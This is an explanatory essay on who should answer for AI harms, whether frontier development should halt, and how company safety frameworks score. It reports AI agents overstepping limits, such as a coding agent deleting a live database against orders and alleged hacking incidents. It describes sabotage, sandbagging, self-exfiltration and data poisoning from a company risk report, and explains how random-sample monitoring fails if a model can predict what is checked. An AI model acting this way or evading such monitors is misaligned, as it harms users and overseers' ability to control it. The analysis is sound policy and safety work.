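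Minnesota's legislators decided that AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people were not worth the harm, and banned companies from providing them. The law took effect on August 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts protected speech. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge refused to suspend the law and called the ban on providing such tools "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. But according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm to the company. xAI has appealed, so the courts may still decide that Minnesota has to pursue users instead.

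The developer has the strongest claim to be the cheapest avoider when a model acts against its instructions, because a fault in the model affects every company that uses it. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent that occasionally deletes files it was told to leave alone. Close supervision would cost each company $1,000 a year, or $10 million in total. If the developer could train the model to stop doing this for $2 million, it should, even though it would pay far more than any single deployer. A mistake about one airline's fares, by contrast, is best fixed at that airline.

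Deployers still decide how much damage an agent can do when it doesn't follow instructions. In July 2025 a coding agent that the software company Replit had built on other companies' models deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. In response, Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones, which was easier for Replit to do than for the companies that trained the models.

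The customer had given the right instruction, so it would be odd to presume that he was at fault. Yet a16z's rule could presume the user to be at fault even when an agent breaks the law on its own initiative. In Gabriel Weil's example of an agent that steals identities, the innocent user would have to show that the developer was clearly to blame.

### Open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and change the model, so responsibility shifts towards deployers. The French developer Mistral made this argument after the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, gave it a failing grade in a safety index. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said businesses can fine-tune its models and build in the safety controls their circumstances require. It added that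 it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

In July, Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to analyse the attack, which supports Mistral's argument. A hospital or bank may also have good reasons to adjust a model's safeguards itself. Mistral has an obvious interest in the argument. So does a16z, which led a large investment in Mistral in 2023 and says that making users liable would encourage open models.

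The argument is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal can change the safeguards too. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing most of the refusals from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, so its easiest chance to prevent misuse comes before publication. Open weights therefore justify giving more responsibility to a bank that adapts a model, but they also make the developer's decision to publish more important.

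### How Colorado divides the duties

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators postponed the law, xAI sued to stop it, and on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, the governor signed a narrower replacement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, along with the risk management programmes and impact assessments that businesses had complained about.

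From January 1, 2027, a developer that sells AI for such decisions must tell deployers what it is for, what kinds of data went into its training, and when they should not use it. Deployers must tell people that they use it. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the AI played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

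Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also divides liability in discrimination lawsuits. Courts must allocate fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer pays only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the employer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant may get only $30,000, because the new law does not itself make either company pay the other's share. Neither company can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other, and a deployer cannot excuse a decision by saying it used AI.

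The developer of a general chatbot can mostly stay outside these rules by not marketing it for such decisions and forbidding customers to use it for them. If an employer ignored those terms and used the chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer alone would probably be responsible for meeting the duties. This follows BSA's principle closely. But a developer might know that many customers ignore its terms, and it could discourage this more easily than the state could find those customers.

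The main weakness of Colorado's approach may be the difficulty of finding violators. There are only a handful of frontier developers, but thousands of businesses may use AI to make decisions about people. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee. Even a16z warns that rules on use become "paper tigers" if enforcers lack resources.

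The attorney general plans to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that this statement does not bind him, so businesses cannot rely on it. People who receive an unfair decision have the opposite worry, that he will follow it, since most unfair decisions are probably careless rather than intentional.

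### Driverless cars

British law on driverless cars moves responsibility from the user to a company. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road and ready to intervene. The safety principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard. The company must be reputable and financially sound, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

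The person in the driving seat of a self-driving car is not guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself, but must still pay tolls and be fit and qualified to drive. The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives the person a set period to take control. Someone who does nothing can be liable for what happens after that period. If no one in the car is in charge, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them. A company can face criminal liability if it gives false safety information that leads to a death or serious injury, according to the law firm Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

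The Act mainly deals with prevention and punishment, while an earlier British law, from 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was at fault.

The main provisions of the 2024 Act were not yet in force in May 2026, so nobody knows how well they will work. They are also hard to copy for general-purpose AI. A British authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances a car can drive itself, but no one could list all the circumstances in which people might use a chatbot. Regulators could more easily authorise particular uses, such as recommending doses in a hospital, and name a responsible company for each.

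### When nobody seems to be in control

British legislators excused drivers because it is unfair to blame people for something they do not control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this reasoning could excuse everybody. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict its behaviour, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unjust to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

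Most of today's models keep the same weights once they are on sale, but their developers still cannot predict everything the models will do. If Matthias is right, a deployer might escape blame for a disobedient agent by arguing that it had no real control over the agent, and the developer could argue much the same.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the wrong people often get the blame when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the companies behind it. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a light showed operators that the control system had signalled a valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.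 Elish drew on a few well-known accidents, so her work does not show how common this pattern is.

A fatal crash in Arizona partly fits the pattern. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault and not just a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the work.

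A rule that made users responsible for AI could create many more crumple zones. An employer might ask a clerk to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day, then blame the clerk for the bad ones. Colorado's definition of human review partly guards against this. The reviewer needs training, relevant evidence and authority to change the decision, and must not simply accept the AI's answer. California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only if a business makes a decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They set similar conditions for what counts as involvement, but a business that meets them avoids the rules altogether, so it has a reason to put a person between the AI and the decision.

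Several philosophers deny that Matthias's gap exists. *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, 2017) defends everyday ideas of responsibility, which already cover people who knowingly take risks. Someone who releases a dog with an unpredictable temper in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they could not predict which one. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a military commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does by controlling whether the attack happens, even without controlling the weapon's every choice.

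Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible involves more than blame. People can also demand an explanation or insist that somebody put things right, even when the technology is unpredictable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that sometimes nobody will be to blame, but do not find this troubling. If an exceptional flood destroys a bridge that engineers built to a reasonable standard, there may be no culprit, though the people who set the standard are at fault if it was too low.

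These replies are convincing when applied to companies that knew a system could misbehave and chose to use it anyway. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool after reading about its errors has accepted a risk on its patients' behalf, and should explain and pay for the harm even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. The replies are much less convincing when applied to a nurse whose manager tells her to follow the tool's advice. She did not choose the tool, may never have seen its error rate and might lose her job for ignoring it, even though she is the person closest to the patient.

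## The case for halting development until safety is shown

Developers, governments, courts and deployers can share the work of managing AI risk only if somebody knows how to manage it. Supporters of a halt think nobody does, at least for the systems the leading companies want to build next. They believe a company that says its product might kill everyone should stop developing it unless it can show how it would prevent this.

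### The argument and its supporters

The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier developers are trying to build AI that could kill everyone, and the chance that it would is too high to ignore.
2. Nobody can yet show how to prevent this.
3. Nobody could answer or pay for such a disaster afterwards, so only prevention matters.
4. Anyone who wants to expose other people to a deadly risk must first show that the risk is acceptably small.
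5. A halt would reduce the risk.

Developers must therefore stop until they can show that their systems are safe, and if they refuse, somebody must force them to. Few people would dispute that explanations and compensation are useless once everyone is dead. The argument's other premises are all open to challenge.

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, as well as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and tens of thousands of others. In 2023 the institute asked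 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no leading developer agreed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want an international treaty to prevent anyone from building it.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

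On November 12, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a court in San Francisco to stop each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order they want would also bar the defendants from letting AI on its own conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

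The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both of which California's attorney general is using against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two concern development: making AI that improves itself, and pursuing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developer's control.

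Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* starts with the attack on Hugging Face and adds several later incidents. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. If true, these incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control the agents they already have, though none came close to killing anyone.

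On the larger danger, the groups quote AI companies and their leaders. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei said last year that there was about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

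Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

### How good the evidence of danger is

The executives' statements are weaker evidence of extinction risk than they seem. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Amodei's figure covers every way that AI could go very badly. Warnings can also be good advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) is more useful because it reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, most of whom had no product to promote. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly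 permanent and severe loss of human power. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and nobody knows how to measure such a chance, so 5% is a rough guess, but it is still far too high to ignore.

The statements are much better evidence of what the executives believed when they went ahead. It is wrong for someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that a gun is loaded to fire it at a crowd, even if it turns out to be empty. Executives can answer that they expect to reduce the danger before they build the most dangerous systems, but that defence works only if they have a way to do it.

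The four nonprofits suing AI companies say the companies do not control their frontier models, because the models are "black boxes" that their own makers do not fully understand. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) objects that a company can control something without understanding it completely, and that society allows medicines and aircraft without total certainty. He is right that complete understanding is not always necessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body. But they had seen its effects on a great many patients, and there is no comparable experience with superintelligence.

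### Moving the burden of proof

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug mixed with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require the company to test the mixture. Regulators could act against the company mainly because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it didn't. The owner said he could not have foreseen the deaths and felt no responsibility for them. In 1938 Congress made manufacturers give regulators evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked.

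No US law requires an AI developer to prove that its product is safe, so officials are in a similar position when they have to ask whether the developer described it truthfully. Moving the burden of proof to developers would matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. If experts cannot tell whether a planned model has a 0.01% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, its developer can currently go ahead, but a rule like the one for medicines would stop the developer until it had shown that the model was safe.

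The comparison has limits. Drug regulators accept some risk, and they approve highly toxic cancer treatments because the expected benefit to patients is greater than the harm. They also let companies develop a drug and try it on volunteers, in stages, before deciding whether to approve it for sale. Supporters of a halt want to restrict development itself, and they can point to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Hugging Face, unlike the volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part.

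### What could count as proof

If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular reaction, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. More generally, *n* trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below 3/*n*. A developer whose model completed three billion tasks harmlessly could be equally confident that it would cause a disaster in fewer than one in a billion similar tasks. But that result would not cover tasks that give the model a real opportunity to take control of something, because tests do not provide one. Unlike a drug, a model might be able to tell that it is being tested, and a misaligned model might behave well until it had a real opportunity.

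Other industries have had to prove safety without being able to test for the worst disasters. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Britain then required offshore operators to write a "safety case", a structured argument that they have identified and controlled the major dangers. The regulator must accept it before a platform can operate. An AI safety case would resemble the risk reports Anthropic already publishes, except that the company could not proceed until somebody outside it had accepted the case.

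The easiest safety case to make is that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Once models have that ability, the developer would have to show that its controls would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. Outside experts could test this by training a copy of the model to escape and seeing whether it succeeded. If the copy repeatedly failed, that would be fairly convincing evidence for a model about as capable as the experts, but not for one that could think of methods they had missed. For superintelligence, a developer would probably have to read a model's aims from its internal workings, and nobody can do that reliably yet.

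A developer might therefore be able to meet a demanding standard for its next model but not for superintelligence. The order that the four groups want would treat both alike. It would also prevent companies from building slightly more capable models in stages and learning from each, though they could still study their existing models. The 2025 statement is better targeted because it covers only superintelligence, but it fails to say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

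### The cost of waiting

Requiring proof causes delays, and some people die while they wait. AIDS activists made this complaint about American drug regulators in the 1980s, and the regulators began giving patients earlier access to promising treatments.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. On these figures, a one-year halt would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who takes the researchers' 5% seriously should find a halt worthwhile, as long as safety research makes progress during it. Without that progress, those 6 million people would have died with no reduction in the danger.

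Supporters can also answer that a halt doesn't have to take away the benefits AI already offers. The proposed order would leave existing models on sale, and scientists could keep using them to look for new medicines.

### Rivals abroad and the problem of checking

A California court order against five developers would not bind Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, or the American developers that the groups did not sue. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that President Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. Supporters of a halt reply that no country benefits from being first to build something that kills everyone.

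The strength of that reply depends on how likely racing is to cause extinction. In a hypothetical example with two countries, each values being ahead at 100, being level at 80, being behind at 60 and extinction at 0. If both race, they finish level on average. Each country that races has a separate chance of causing extinction, and the table shows one country's expected value if that chance is 10% or 30%.

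| Average value to one country | 10% risk from each racer | 30% risk from each racer |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 65 | 39 |
| **It stops and its rival races** | 54 | 42 |
| **It races and its rival stops** | 90 | 70 |
| **Both stop** | 80 | 80 |

If the risk is 30%, a country does better by stopping, whatever its rival does. At 10%, it does better by racing either way, so both countries race and get 65 each, when they could have had 80 if both stopped. A country acting in its own interest will therefore stop alone only if it thinks the danger is very high. An agreement to stop together makes sense at much lower risks, which is why many supporters of a halt want a treaty.

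Each side would need to know that the other had stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and ran a huge secret programme. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of any site with more computing power than eight of the best chips of 2024.

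More efficient methods would gradually make a limit on chips ineffective, along with the computing thresholds in the American state laws. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also outlaw publishing research on such methods, but a few people sharing ideas would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. A treaty might hold for several years, which could be valuable, but probably not indefinitely.

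Companies can also stop voluntarily. After Florida asked a judge to block its new models, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable ones until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reported. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. Stopping together is legally riskier. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. The companies would have a much better defence if a government or court had ordered the halt.

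### Whether a court should order it

The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates that lawyers were already sceptical in September about suing to prevent an AI disaster. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private groups can sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. These groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI, Swenson reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so they have a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

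The next obstacle is greater. Hetzscholdt points out that proving AI is dangerous does not prove that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. Californian judges can decline to issue an order that would require settling complex economic policy, and the companies could argue that legislators considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose disclosure over a ban. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at biology and worse at translation, and a trial court has no staff to test it.

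Supporters can reply that legislators do not approve of a practice merely by failing to ban it, and that courts often freeze a situation while they hear a case to prevent irreversible harm. Preventing such harm is a good reason for a judge to act, but it supports a narrower order better than the one the four groups want. The eight states suing OpenAI have asked for something closer to that narrower order. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This would put the burden of proof on OpenAI for the work that most threatens human control and leave it free to do the rest. It would still be hard to enforce, because OpenAI could have an engineer approve experiments that an AI had designed and run, and call the result human research.

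## What company risk plans actually say

Anyone deciding whether to trust, regulate or stop an AI developer needs to know what it already plans to do about the dangers it describes. The leading companies publish such plans, but they are often more precise about the good their products will do than about how they will manage the dangers.

### Promised benefits and planned precautions

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made some of the boldest predictions in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks that very powerful AI, once it exists, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. He admits he is guessing, but he is specific about what he expects and roughly when.

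The same knowledge of biology could help people make weapons. If a model could replace the rare experts who can invent a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases", identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect them early. It does not say how many uses it will cover, when it will finish or what it will spend. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment on known weapons, promising to keep its filters at least as robust as the first version it deployed.

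Anthropic sets dates for some of its safety goals, but a dated goal can require little. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists a goal of launching "moonshot R&D" projects meant to find much stronger forms of security. Anthropic marked this goal complete in April, after choosing two projects and starting work on them. Its goal of finding jailbreaks better than outsiders do was more demanding because it required a result.

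At OpenAI, the promised benefit and the danger are almost the same. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company had an internal goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though he added that it might miss that goal. He said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing. The OpenAI Foundation also announced an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

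OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats fully automated AI research as a "critical" danger. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it has not said what those would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues for the non-profit SaferAI, found that OpenAI describes in detail how it would secure a model at the lower "high" level but not at the critical one.

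| | Precise? | Dated? | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic on curing disease** | Yes, with figures | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | No sum given |
| **Anthropic on new biological weapons** | Partly | No | No sum given |
| **OpenAI on automated research** | Partly | March 2028 | $1.4 trillion for computing of all kinds |
| **OpenAI on safeguards for automated research** | The threshold is, the safeguards are not | No | No sum given |

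The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, while Amodei faces no penalty if cancer deaths fall by less than he predicted. But the public has to weigh the risks against the benefits, and it can't do that if only the benefits have numbers.

### Seven questions to ask of a plan

A plan is useful to outsiders if they can later tell whether the company followed it. It should therefore name the hazard, what the company will measure, the threshold for action, the action it will take, who decides, who outside the company checks, and what happens if the company fails to comply. OpenAI's commitment on critical self-improvement is a good one to test against this list because it is among the more specific in the industry.

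| Question | What OpenAI says | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **What is the hazard?** | AI research speeds up so much that current oversight cannot keep pace | Yes |
| **What will it measure?** | How quickly each new generation of models arrives, compared with 2024 | Partly, since "generation" is loose |
| **What is the threshold?** | A generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or a model becomes a superhuman research scientist | The first part is, the second is vague |
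| **What will it do?** | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards | Yes, but the safeguards are missing |
| **Who decides?** | OpenAI's leadership, usually after advice from an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision | Yes |
| **Who checks from outside?** | Third parties may test safeguards if OpenAI thinks it necessary and good tests exist | No |
| **What if it fails to act?** | No penalty in the framework | No |

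Unusually, the threshold includes a number, but it could be met very late. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a normal generation takes about 20 weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before it was sure it had crossed the threshold. In 2024, that much progress would have taken more than a year. The other trigger, a superhuman research scientist, could come sooner, but OpenAI's managers would have to recognise it without an agreed test.

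The last two answers matter most for accountability. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has crossed the threshold, and they also answer for it if stopping makes the company miss its 2028 goal. California's penalties would be small compared with the cost of delaying a product on which the company is spending so heavily. OpenAI could also use its clause on competitors to lower its requirements.

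### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and her co-authors did something similar on a larger scale. They assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it ignored the subject and 100% if its commitment was exemplary, with tentative wording such as "we may consider" earning less than "we will".

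Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, and xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest. The median was 18%.

According to the study, a company that copied the best commitment among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%.

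| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk identification** | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| **Risk governance** | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

So a typical company could triple its score by adopting commitments that other companies have already made, which makes it hard to argue that better plans are impractical. But I wouldn't treat 54% as proof that one company could do all of it, because taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select cases where the graders were lenient. Also, 16 of the 65 best commitments came from companies other than the five frontier developers in the study, and a company that is nowhere near building a dangerous model can easily promise to be strict about it.

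Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension because even combining the companies' best scores gives only 39%. The median score for risk identification, however, is a point lower than the median for analysis and evaluation. They suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, but that good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

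A basic part of risk analysis is saying how much risk is acceptable, but no company in the study gives both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high. Aviation regulators expect designers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers can't calculate such a figure with any confidence, but they could still publish a target for other people to challenge.

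None of the twelve companies sets targets for how well its safeguards must work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. These targets would be easier to set because companies can test safeguards directly. Nine companies score zero on looking for kinds of risk they have not already thought of, and the median score for measures against loss of control is 6%.

Plans can also become less precise. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to double the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 replaced the figure and the years with a comparison to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to argue that the company has crossed the threshold.

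The study measures documents, not conduct, so a company can score well through good drafting despite being careless, or badly because it writes little despite being careful. The study also does not judge whether thresholds are set at the right level. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced. The researchers reduce these problems by publishing their reasoning for all 780 scores. The percentages depend heavily on the criteria they chose, so 18% does not mean that companies manage 18% of the risk. The specific gaps are more informative, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

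### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. For the summer edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. They used public evidence and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
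|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | F |
| **xAI** | F | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | F |

The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. The institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds C-, but the highest grade in its table is D+. The reviewers gave some credit for work such as Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also argued that detecting a dangerous model does not prevent it from doing harm.

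Of the eight companies graded the previous winter, only Meta improved its grade. Grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and did not change for the other three.

There are reasonable objections to these grades. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and Axios pointed out that several of its reviewers share its worries. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off could see no need to grade companies on existential safety, and so not be troubled by a D+.

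A severe panel would probably lower every company's grade, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. SaferAI's researchers used a different method and also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, though they placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments. The companies have little reason to object to being asked for their plan, since several say they are trying to build superintelligence and that it could be extremely dangerous.

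A more awkward problem is that the method may partly measure openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the reviewers also need evidence to judge the other 27. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and three of those four failed overall. Careless companies may also be the ones that ignore surveys, but a company that kept its good practices private would score much the same. Mistral also complains that the approach penalises open models.

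This matters less for judging accountability than it would for measuring safety alone. A company that keeps its precautions secret may be safe, but outsiders have no reason to believe it is.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers its models up to July 15, including an internal one called Model 2 that the company does not plan to release.

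Its most formal argument concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings. This is the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation deliberately tampers with the organisation's work, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research (sandbagging) or actively undermine it. It could hide flaws in code for future models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

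Anthropic then divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. The expected harm from each is *P* × *H* × *U*, where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

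For each kind of misalignment, the risk is low if at least one factor is small enough. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so *P* is high for known misalignment, but it argues that *H* is low. It thinks *P* is very low for severe problems that appear everywhere, because they would almost certainly have shown up in training or testing. It is less confident about problems that appear only in special circumstances, but expects its safeguards to catch most of them.

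The argument about safeguards is that a model would probably have to try several times to do serious damage, and monitors need to catch it only once. Suppose monitors examine a random 5% of a model's actions and recognise every harmful one they examine. The chance that they miss all of 50 harmful actions is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so they would catch at least one 92% of the time. But this works only if the model cannot tell which actions the monitors examine. Anthropic admits that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict.

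Most of the case therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against the company without its staff or monitors noticing. The evidence is that in tests the models are poor at complicated reasoning they do not write down and at disguising what they do. Anthropic concedes that if the first claim is wrong, many of the others fail too.

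A small doubt about that claim can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false, and Anthropic is 95% sure it is true. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that the first claim is false, so more evidence for the other seven would barely change the total.

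Anthropic also admits that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which weakens the results, and that sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is hard to detect. It says dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow, and that its assessment covers only the models it already has.

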